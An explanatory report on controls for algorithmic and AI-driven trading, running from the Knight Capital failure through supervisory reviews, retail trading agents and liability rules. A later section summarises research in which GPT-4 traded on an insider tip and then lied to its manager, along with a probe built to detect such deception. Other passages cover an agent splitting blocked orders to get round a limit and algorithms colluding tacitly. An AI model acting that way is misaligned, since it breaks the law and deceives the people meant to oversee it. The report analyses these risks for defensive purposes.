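Knight Capital, which handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software release. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

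In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

The first signs of trouble came at about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, when some pre-market orders reached Knight's system. By the time the market opened at 9.30, the firm's software had sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

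After the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this on to the order router, the software that sent orders to the market.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise alerts, and its figures were late and inaccurate because of the high volume. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where a position came from.

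The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. An SEC press release says the router sent more than 4 million orders; the settlement order says "millions". Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

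The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight's 9.5 per cent price collar didn't apply to orders like these, which were for the opening auction and had arrived before the open. A limit based on net exposure would also have understated the problem, because the long and short positions totalled $6.65 billion but differed by only $350 million.

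| Stage | What went wrong | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | A new test of the old code |
| Late July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second technician |
| 8.01 to 9.30 a.m. | Staff did not act on 97 emails | An alert that someone had to investigate before the open |
| First excess child orders | The router sent more shares than customers had ordered | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
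| Position passed $2 million | The limit could not block orders | An exposure limit connected to the router |
| Staff looked for the fault | The router kept trading | A kill switch and a rule for when to use it |

The SEC says the second technician's check and a procedure for acting on the emails could each have prevented the whole event. The later controls would only have reduced the damage, but they don't depend on anyone knowing the cause. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a $2 million limit connected to the router would have stopped the router within about a second, while a person who disconnected it after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of positions. The real pace probably varied, and Knight might have needed a higher limit for normal business, but at the average pace even a $50 million limit would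 have stopped the router within about 20 seconds.

Knight had missed earlier chances to review its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. In the annual certification in March 2012, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without certifying that it complied. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error. Correct wording probably wouldn't have made the certificate more useful, because the reviews behind it hadn't covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

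Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) checked ten firms that trade with their own money for compliance with RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so orders that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm.

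The weaknesses were mostly in the human side of the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large number of market-abuse alerts. Some firms tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations.

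The FCA based its findings on the firms' self-assessments and documents, a data request and meetings. It didn't publish how many faulty orders the controls stopped, so "adequate" is a supervisor's judgement, not a measured success rate. It gave all ten firms individual feedback. According to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it also used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) with two of the firms to ensure they improved.

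Regulators tend to fine firms long after the failure. The SEC's order against Knight came more than 14 months after the event, and Citi's UK fines took about two years. Supervisory reviews are therefore a better guide to current weaknesses than enforcement cases.

EU supervisors jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls in response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA then published its briefing in February 2026. The briefing sets out what supervisors expect, but ESMA describes it as non-binding.

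ESMA expects firms to check the total of the child orders against the parent order, partly to stop an algorithm that is stuck in a loop. This check addresses Knight's fault almost exactly. ESMA says that limits on individual child orders aren't enough. It also says that the head of a trading desk isn't independent enough to serve as the second monitor of the desk's own traders. Firms should also record how often each control is triggered. They can use these records to find limits that have never blocked an order and may be too loose, or that block orders every day and may be leading staff to look for ways around them.

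### How far the controls carry over to AI agents

The FSB says systematic trading firms and large asset managers adopted traditional machine learning early. ESMA reports that some firms now use more advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals. A conventional algorithm then turns the signals into orders, often without human intervention.

Price collars, size limits and exposure limits still work without human approval, because they check the order itself, however it was produced. If a language model misreads "1.5mm" and submits an order for 1.5 billion shares, an ordinary size limit blocks it as it would a typing error. A kill switch can also cancel an agent's orders, as it can any other orders.

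An agent may respond to a blocked order by trying another way to place it. If software rejects an order for $2 million, an agent whose goal is to buy that amount might send 20 orders for $100,000 each. It could do this without intending to evade the limit, because agents often divide tasks into smaller steps. A cumulative limit would stop the smaller orders once they reached the permitted total. The limits also have to be in a system that the agent can't change, and only a person should be able to approve an exception.

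Testing works less well for AI agents than for conventional algorithms. Developers can run a conventional algorithm on past market data and see what it does at each price. An agent may also read news, emails and research, and a small difference in wording can change its decision. It may even respond differently to the same text. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A supplier's update to a rented language model could have the same effect, and RTS 6 also makes firms responsible for trading software they buy.

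The largest gap is orders that a firm permits but the agent places for a bad reason. Suppose an asset manager lets an agent buy up to $250,000 of any large US company's shares. The agent finds an email about a takeover that one of these companies hasn't announced, and buys $200,000 of that company's shares at the market price. The order is permitted, normally priced and within every limit, but it may be illegal insider trading.

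The US rule requires brokers to enforce a list of restricted securities, but the list would stop the order only if compliance had already added the company. Surveillance might flag the purchase after the takeover becomes public, but order and transaction data won't show that the agent had read the email. The firm would need to keep a record of what the agent read, though it would do better to prevent the agent from opening that mailbox.

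The agent can also trade for a reason that is bad but lawful. For example, it might mistake an old profit warning for a new one and sell a sound investment. An exposure limit caps the loss from this mistake, so a firm could accept some such errors, as it does with human traders. It can't accept insider trading on the same grounds, because insider trading is illegal even if the amount is small.

Firms stopped approving individual orders because algorithms were too fast for people, but agents are not always that fast. If an agent makes 20 investment decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each, the reviews take 100 minutes. The firm could have a person approve each parent order and leave the thousands of child orders to software. It would still be trading algorithmically under EU rules, so it would need all the other controls. The reviewer would also need to see whatever the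 agent had read, just as the checker of a trade ticket needs to see the source.

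## Generative AI in trading decisions

Most of the generative AI that banks have described on their trading desks finds or summarises information, and a trader decides what to do with it. Some retail brokers have gone further and let customers' AI agents place orders. The table lists these uses from least to most delegated.

| What the AI does | Public example | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
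| Summarises research | TD Securities' assistant | The trader or salesperson |
| Answers questions about trading data | Jefferies' trade assistant | The trader |
| Drafts a quote | An industry scenario with no named firm | A sales trader, or nobody if the result goes straight to the pricing software |
| Recommends a trade | TD Securities' assistant; research agents at unnamed banks | The trader |
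| Places an order | Robinhood's agents for individual investors | The customer, who can approve each order or only set limits |

### From answering questions to placing orders

The fullest first-hand account is AWS's *Building trade assistant*, a post by staff of the US investment bank Jefferies and AWS, its cloud supplier. It describes an assistant for equity traders. A trader types a question such as "Give me the sector breakdown for trading in the U.S." The agent looks up which database tables hold the data, and Anthropic's Claude writes a database query in SQL. Other software adds filters so that the trader sees only data she is allowed to see. The query then runs on live or historical data, and a separate program draws any chart, which reduces the risk that the language model will invent figures.

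The post describes no way for the assistant to place an order, so the trader makes every trading decision, but she may base it on the wrong numbers. If she asks which clients sold the most bank shares this month and the query leaves out trades booked in London, the chart will accurately show an incomplete set of trades. She might call the third-largest seller and never learn who the largest was. A line of text under the chart, such as "New York trades only", would let her spot the omission without reading SQL.

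AWS reports efficiency gains but gives no error rate. ZenML's *AI-Powered Trade Assistant for Equities Trading Workflows* (2025), a summary of a talk by the two companies, reports that a trial with about 50 users cut time spent on routine analysis by 80 per cent, but does not explain how this was measured.

TD Securities, the investment bank of Canada's TD Bank, built its assistant on OpenAI's GPT. According to American Banker's *'Give me five trade ideas'*, the developers worked with the sales and trading team and taught the model to write like a researcher or a salesperson. Asking for trade ideas delegates more than asking for facts, because the trader can reject any idea the assistant offers but can't consider the ones it leaves out. The FSB describes research agents at large banks and brokers that compare hedging strategies across several sources of market data. Early results suggest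 that these agents save time, but that doesn't show whether traders choose better hedges.

Hedge funds use AI agents to propose whole strategies. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, which reads like a promotional article, describes a system at Man Group called AlphaGPT. One agent suggests an idea, another writes the code to test it, and a third checks the statistics and the economic reasoning. Man Group says the system produced dozens of viable concepts in minutes. Balyasny, another hedge fund firm, says one of its agents cut an analysis of economic scenarios from two days to about 30 minutes. These figures come from the firms themselves and measure speed.

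The best public description of generative AI drafting quotes is a hypothetical example in *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body. In the example, a system reads a firm's notes, emails and calls with a client whenever the client asks for a price. It finds that the client has been trading less than agreed and recommends moving the client to a less favourable pricing tier. The recommendation may go to a sales trader or directly to the pricing software.

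In the bond trade described at the start, a worse tier might change the quote from 99.25 to 99.35 and cost the client $10,000. If the client had traded less only because it was merging two funds, a salesperson who knew that would have ignored the recommendation, but software that receives only the new tier can't take the merger into account. FMSB warns that the firm might also struggle to explain why two similar clients got different prices.

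Individual investors can already let AI agents place trades for them. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate account. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that these agents can read balances, positions and past orders, and buy and sell shares. In late September Robinhood extended this to people without technical skills. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access to ready-made agents, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A customer can ask for $200 of Ford shares or set up a "Loop" that checks the market each morning and trades if certain conditions hold.

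Robinhood customers can make the agent ask before each trade, which puts a human in the loop. They can also leave this off and only limit how much the agent trades at a time, which leaves them in command but not in the loop. In the May version, customers got a notification for every trade, but a notification can't stop an order that has already executed. In its risk disclosure, Robinhood calls such strategies "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

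Robinhood says more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for agents, and Roberts reports that agents transact on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the number probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades. At Moomoo, a broker that introduced agents in April, the head of the US business estimates that agents could execute about 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*.

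Examples from professional investors are harder to find. *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026), an April press release from the small US investment manager Lumenai Investments, announces a fund in which AI agents would make the decisions and people would supervise governance, risk and strategy. The fund was expected to start around 1 June. It had no operating history, and the release doesn't show that the agents have traded. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) reports that the deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian describes AI-driven execution that works with human oversight, but "AI-driven" can also mean older kinds of machine learning.

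In June, the FSB found little evidence that anyone used generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare order instructions. Its source on autonomous trading is the review by FMSB, an industry body, which says practitioners don't believe generative AI is used in direct trading, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. That evidence comes from FMSB's discussions with its own members about wholesale markets and dates from February, before Robinhood's launch.

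### Why banks hold back

The FSB says banks are cautious about using AI for core front-office decisions because of heightened risk and concerns about explainability, which is how well people can understand how a system reached its output. Its case study from a trading business suggests that performance is at least as important a reason.

A large international bank developed a machine-learning model that it expected to outperform its conventional model. In tests, the new model didn't do so consistently, and its results weren't stable enough. Its training data also didn't represent the data it would process in use, and its greater complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The case study doesn't identify the bank or the model's purpose, and it doesn't describe the model as generative AI. It shows how one bank made such a decision, but gives little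 evidence of how often banks reach the same result.

Limited explainability alone is a weak reason for the caution about generative AI in trading decisions. Systematic trading firms already use machine-learning models that can be hard to explain, and the FSB accepts limited explainability in fraud detection if the model predicts better. FMSB argues that firms should focus on monitoring a model's outputs, because a price forecast can be checked against the actual price even if nobody knows how the model produced it.

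This works for a model that makes thousands of forecasts a day. It works badly for a few large investment decisions. Say a new model really is better than the old one by 2 percentage points a year, but the yearly difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the advantage isn't luck, the bank would need about

(1.96 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 96 years of results.

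Banks cannot wait that long, so they have to judge the model partly by whether its reasons make sense. A language model's main advantage is that it can weigh news, filings and conversations, which tend to matter for these slower decisions. Poor explainability therefore does more harm here than in high-speed trading, because the bank has little other evidence of whether the model works.

Liability can explain why Robinhood lets models from OpenAI and Anthropic place orders, while TD Securities and Jefferies use models from the same suppliers to answer questions. The technology is similar, but Robinhood makes its customers responsible for every trade, including those the agent makes without asking. A bank that trades for its own account would bear the loss. The comparison is imperfect, since a bank's orders are much larger and a broker gains when its customers trade more. Even so, it is hard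 to see how explainability or performance could account for the difference, because nobody has shown that these agents perform well for retail customers either.

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, also considers the question open. In *AI in capital markets balancing innovation and integrity*, it calls on supervisors to define clear accountability standards before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale.

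Performance therefore best explains the only recorded postponement of a model, and liability best explains the difference between brokers and banks. Explainability matters mainly because, without it, a bank has more trouble telling whether a model is good and who was at fault when it loses money.

### How researchers build and test trading agents

A typical trading agent works in a loop. It collects prices, news and company reports, retrieves notes on its earlier trades, reasons about what to do, and produces an order or a new set of portfolio weights. It then stores the result of the trade in its memory. Many designs divide the work among several agents that imitate a trading firm, such as analysts that write reports, researchers that argue over them, and a trader that decides. These agents may all be the same language model with different instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence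 that a decision is right, as it is with models that read documents.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies. In 80 of them, a system produced trading actions that the researchers tested, mostly through backtests (applying a strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned), simulations or benchmarks. The review counts how many of the 80 report basic precautions.

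| Precaution | Studies that report it | Studies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping later data out of the period used for development | 50 | 30 |
| Stating transaction costs | 47 | 33 |
| Controlling for companies that failed or left the index | 48 | 32 |
| Stating how orders would execute | 47 | 33 |

A study may have taken a precaution without reporting it. The counts also don't show how many studies took all the precautions, and anywhere from none to 47 could have reported all of the first three.

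Keeping 2024 data out of the period used to tune a trading agent doesn't protect a test of a language model, because the model's original training data may already cover 2024. If the test asks whether to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia in January 2023, a model trained on later news may draw on reports that the shares rose. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact economic figures from before their training cut-off, and that instructing them to ignore later information didn't reliably prevent this. Hiding company names and dates didn't solve the problem either, because the models could often infer them. Testing only on events after the cut-off is safer, but it leaves a much shorter test period.

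Costs can turn a profitable backtest into a loss. An agent that gains 0.05 per cent a day before costs makes 12.5 per cent over 250 trading days, ignoring compounding. Daily trading costs of 0.04 per cent would reduce that gain to 2.5 per cent, and costs of 0.06 per cent would turn it into a 2.5 per cent loss. Language model tokens are a further cost. At 20 cents per trading day, they come to $50 a year, which is trivial for a fund but is 5 per cent of a $1,000 account.

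The choice of shares can also make an agent's results look better than they should. Testing it on today's best-known technology companies favours past winners, because companies that shrank or went bankrupt aren't well known today. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested published strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares, and found that most of the reported advantage shrank or disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

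Readers also see few of the failures. If a researcher tries 20 worthless strategies and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. She can then publish that one without falsifying any numbers. Research agents make this worse because a system can produce dozens of ideas in minutes, each with its own chance of looking good by luck. An agent that checks statistical significance helps only if it accounts for every idea already tried.

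### Tests with real money

A live test avoids the memory problem because future prices cannot be in a model's training data. The best-known is Nof1's Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 from mid-October to 3 November 2025. All six received the same instructions and market data.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
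| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,000, a loss of 28 per cent, while Bitcoin, a natural benchmark, ended the period close to where it began. This is good evidence that a capable general model could lose money very quickly if it had real funds and could borrow to trade.

The ranking is poor evidence about which model trades best. Each model had one account for less than three weeks, and the futures let them take positions larger than their stake. With tenfold leverage, a 3 per cent fall in the price costs 30 per cent of the money put up, so one or two trades can decide the ranking. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on live prices without real money. In that test, a higher position on a popular general ranking of chatbots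 didn't imply better trading.

Qwen gained 22 per cent in one short contest, so Republic World goes too far in claiming that every serious attempt to let an AI model trade money by itself has gone badly. However, a single gain over such a short period is no evidence of skill.

The returns quoted for 2026 mostly come from customers. A 19-year-old investor and content creator told the Hindustan Times that an agent trading options helped him turn $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, and that one trade returned over 500 per cent. If he had put $600 into that trade, it would have earned at least $3,000 of his $5,000 gain. He gives no benchmark, and people whose agents lost money are less likely to talk to a newspaper.

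Brokers could provide much better evidence than a few success stories. Robinhood, for example, could publish the median one-year return of all its agent accounts, after trading and token costs, next to an index fund's return. The median would need to include closed accounts, because otherwise it would omit customers who lost money and quit. The comparison wouldn't show that agents cause better or worse results, because customers who choose them may already trade differently.

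### Safeguards missing from published designs

Builders often start from academic designs. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a September 2026 study, they assessed how well 15 designs would handle a market shock and false or manipulated information.

None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None both checks where a piece of news came from and confirms it with a second source. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a position limit or a cap on losses outside the model. An instruction to the model to keep losses small is not a pre-trade control, because the model can misread it or fail to follow it.

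The seven code releases also can't send orders to a market. Anyone who wants to trade with them has to add that function, and could add limits at the same time. A regulated broker's controls would also apply to orders sent through it, but these protect the broker and may be far too loose for one customer's savings. The finding therefore covers only what builders would copy if they changed nothing else, and it can't show how many live systems lack limits.

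The ratings involve judgement, and when Wang and Saxena had a language model repeat the assessment, its answers differed from the human experts' on 53 per cent of the individual judgements. The absence of a hard limit in the code deserves more weight than a score for how well a design anticipates a crash, because it is easier to verify.

The researchers also estimated the harm that could result from the missing controls. They gave three current language models a position in a share and a false news report, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved in the same way, one false headline caused a crash in every run. In another test, without false news, agents that tended to sell when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. A simulated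 version of the pause that US exchanges apply to large shares didn't start in any of the 300 false-headline runs.

People also fall for false news. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. The simulation adds the effect of many agents making the same mistake at once. It also assumes the worst case, since each agent sells its whole position in one order and all the orders arrive almost together. In a real market, agents would have different instructions, holdings and speeds, and other investors might buy. The crash sizes are best read as a comparison between markets with and without limits, not as a forecast of what Robinhood's customers could cause.

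### An insider trade in a simulation

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test much like the takeover email case in the discussion of order controls. GPT-4 managed shares for an invented company. Its instructions stated that management disapproved of insider trading. Its manager told it that the company was doing badly and needed better results. After its search for good trades failed, a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger.

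The model bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs. When it reported to its manager, it usually gave another reason, such as market trends, and it often repeated the false account when asked directly whether it had known about the merger. The researchers call this deception rather than a poor summary of an honest trade because the model referred to the tip and the need to hide it in written reasoning that it was told nobody would read.

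A manager who judged the agent by its returns and its own reports would have seen excellent profits and found nothing wrong, and might have given it more money.

The scenario later became a standard test. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 also concealed insider trades in a version of it. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal calculations. Across several test sets, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. They still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. A bank that rents a model through a supplier's interface usually can't see these calculations, so it couldn't run such a detector itself.

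The second study shows that the behaviour isn't limited to GPT-4, but it also came from Apollo Research, so it isn't an independent replication. Neither study shows how often an agent at a real firm would trade on inside information. The researchers deliberately combined the tip, the pressure and the opportunity, and no money was at stake. Changing the instructions altered the rate considerably, and newer models may behave differently or recognise the test. The simulation does show that an agent's report can be false even when nobody has asked it to lie, so the report can't replace the firm's record of what the agent read.

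### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Collusion can also look like good performance. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines trading algorithms that use reinforcement learning and are not language models. Each algorithm tries trades of different sizes and gradually favours those that earned the most.

A simplified example shows how traders can earn more by each buying less. Two traders know that a share is worth $9 more than its price, and every million shares they buy in total raises the price they both pay by $1. If they compete, each buys 3 million shares. The price rises by $6, which leaves a profit of $3 a share, or $9 million each. If each buys only 2.25 million, the price rises by $4.50 and each earns about $10.1 million. The people who sell to them then get a lower price, and the market price reflects less of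 what the traders know.

Each trader is tempted to cheat. A trader who buys 3.375 million shares while the other holds back earns about $11.4 million, and the other earns only $7.6 million. Human traders might prevent this with an agreement, which would usually leave messages that surveillance staff could find.

Without any agreement or communication, the algorithms in the simulation earned higher profits than competition would allow. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In one, an algorithm traded cautiously as long as prices suggested that the others did too, and traded aggressively for a while when they didn't, which made cheating unprofitable. This worked only when there was little random trading, because the algorithms had to infer from prices what the others were doing.

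In the second mechanism, which involves no punishment, an algorithm tries a large trade, loses money because of a random price movement, and stops trying large trades even though they would be profitable on average. If all the algorithms learn in the same flawed way, they all become too cautious, and their joint profits rise. The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

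This result comes from a simulated market with a few well-informed traders who use similar algorithms and have a very long time to learn. In a real market, conditions change before an algorithm can learn so much, and a competitor with a different method can enter and trade more aggressively. The study shows that collusion without communication is possible, but doesn't measure whether it happens in real markets.

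FMSB, an industry body, argues that the risk is in principle no different from that of two human traders or two conventional automated strategies. This is right about the harm, since the sellers lose the same amount either way, but less convincing about detection, because surveillance of human traders relies heavily on what they say to each other. In its own scenario, where two firms' learning algorithms make markets in the same corporate bonds, FMSB calls for independent controls that look for prohibited patterns of behaviour.

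Coordination of this kind is hard to see in one firm's data. If both firms quote wider spreads, each sees only that its profits have risen. A firm can test its own algorithm in a simulation by adding a rival that suddenly trades more aggressively. If the algorithm responds with a burst of loss-making trades, then backs off once the rival does, it may have learned to punish competition. The test wouldn't catch the second mechanism, in which the algorithm has stopped making larger trades after bad luck. To detect that, the firm would have to make the algorithm try larger trades again, often enough for the bad luck to average out.

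## Who is accountable and what regulators require

An AI agent can't pay a fine or lose a licence. If it makes an illegal trade, regulators have to decide which people or firms should answer for it. Most of the rules they apply were written on the assumption that a person made the decision.

### An insider trade that no person decided to make

In the earlier example, an agent reads about an unannounced takeover and buys $200,000 of the target company's shares. Suppose it works for a bank's broker, on a desk that trades with the firm's own money. The agent learned of the takeover from an email written by colleagues who were advising the buyer. One of them had copied the email by mistake to a mailbox that the agent could search. The agent bought 5,000 shares at $40. After the announcement they trade at $52, so the desk has made $60,000. The purchase was within the agent's $250,000 limit, nobody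 approved it, and nobody on the desk had read the email.

Legal liability is about who broke the law and faces the legal consequences. Supervisory responsibility is about who had a duty to prevent the breach, and a regulator can punish someone who neglected that duty even if they never knew about the trade. Blame inside the firm affects who loses a job or a bonus, and it may fall on someone who is neither legally liable nor responsible for supervision.

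Proving that the broker committed insider trading would be hard. In the United States, the SEC has to show intent or recklessness. Under its Rule 10b5-1, a person trades on inside information if she is aware of it when she trades. The advisers were aware of the takeover but didn't trade, and the agent that traded isn't a person. The rule also gives a firm a defence if the individual who made the investment decision didn't know the information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. The broker could say that no one who knew about the takeover decided to buy. The SEC could answer that the defence requires an individual decision-maker and there wasn't one. The wording of the rule, which dates from 2000, doesn't settle the question. If the SEC won, it could seek the $60,000 profit and a penalty of up to three times that amount.

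A charge about the broker's procedures would be easier to prove. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to maintain and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information, and the SEC needn't show that anyone meant to trade on it. If an agent can search a mailbox where advisers' emails may arrive, that suggests the procedures were weak. To defend itself, the broker would have to show how it kept those emails away from the desk, how it tested the agent's access and what the agent had read. The FSB's June draft suggests recording the data and tools an agent uses, along with its reasoning at each decision, and looking for agents that query databases they don't need. The broker would struggle to show that its controls worked without such a log, though the log might also prove the case against it.

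The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in amended form, is stricter about the trade itself. A regulator doesn't have to prove intent in a civil case, and under the regulation's preamble, a firm that trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it. The firm can rebut this by showing that effective internal barriers kept the information from the natural person who made the decision. That defence has the same gap as the American one. EU countries must set the maximum fine on firms for this offence at no less than €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover. The UK's criminal offence of insider dealing applies only to individuals, so if no individual both knew about the takeover and traded, there is probably no crime to prosecute.

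The desk supervisor's position depends on which rule the regulator uses. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a supervisor who fails to supervise "another person" who breaks the law, which is hard to apply if the agent placed the trade. FINRA's Rule 3110 is broader because it requires procedures for each type of business the broker conducts, regardless of how the orders arise. It also requires the broker to review trades for its own account for signs of insider trading. The supervisor would have to show that she followed reasonable procedures and acted on warnings. She would struggle to show this if surveillance flagged the purchase after the announcement and she closed the alert because the agent had written that it was following a market trend. The GPT-4 agent in Apollo Research's simulation gave its manager that kind of explanation for an insider trade.

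The model's owner, the employee who maintains the agent, may have given it access to the mailbox. He would need records showing which sources he had approved, how he had tested them and what he had told the desk. The vendor that supplied the language model neither traded nor knew about the email, so a regulator would struggle to charge it. The broker could sue the vendor under their contract, but vendors often cap damages. If the licence costs $100,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the broker bears any losses above $100,000.

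Insurance may not help either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. The same report found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but few firms used the technology in 2021, so even a small number of later lawsuits would be a large percentage increase.

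| Who may answer | Most likely ground | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Inadequate barriers around inside information | Tested access limits and a log of what the agent read |
| Desk supervisor | Failure to follow or enforce supervisory procedures | Evidence that she reviewed trades and investigated alerts |
| Responsible senior manager | In the UK, failure to take reasonable steps | Records of the risks she considered, the tests she asked for and the limits she set |
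| Model's owner | Breach of internal policy or, in the UK, of conduct rules | Test results and a written list of approved data sources |
| Vendor | Breach of contract | Proof that the model performed as the contract promised |

People will always misaddress emails, but the broker could have kept the agent out of the mailbox. Even so, the adviser who copied the email there by mistake is the easiest person in the firm to blame. The person who asked for the agent to have wider access, perhaps because its returns were disappointing, may not appear in the record of the trade. The FSB's draft recommends a matrix of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and suggests that different people build and monitor the system. A matrix that the firm wrote before the trade is much better evidence than one it wrote during the investigation.

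### US supervision rules and the gap in model-risk guidance

FINRA said in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that the firm can't trace the result. It suggests that firms consider where a person should be in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. Unlike Rule 3110, these suggestions are not binding, so a broker that ignored them would break a rule only if its supervision was unreasonable as a result.

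Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. From 2011 the main text was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. In it, the Fed asked for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people outside the development team should examine a model and be able to get it changed. These reviewers needed competence, influence and the right incentives, much like the ability, authority and incentive that the FSB now wants overseers to have.

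The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management, on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents the agencies rescinded, along with older guidance on credit-scoring models and on models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as risk-based. The new guidance, as quoted by American Banker, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

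Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says that other AI models remain covered and that the guidance applies to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance can therefore cover only part of a trading system. Suppose a language model reads the news and scores each company from −1 to +1, and a conventional machine-learning model turns the scores into order sizes. The guidance covers the second model but not the first, although a wrong score can distort an order as much as a faulty calculation can.

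Leaving language models out of the new guidance matters less than it might seem. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements even for the models it covers. The exclusion also doesn't exempt language models from securities law. SR 11-7 was already an awkward fit for them because it defined a model as a method for producing quantitative estimates, and an agent that writes to a client or picks a share doesn't clearly do that.

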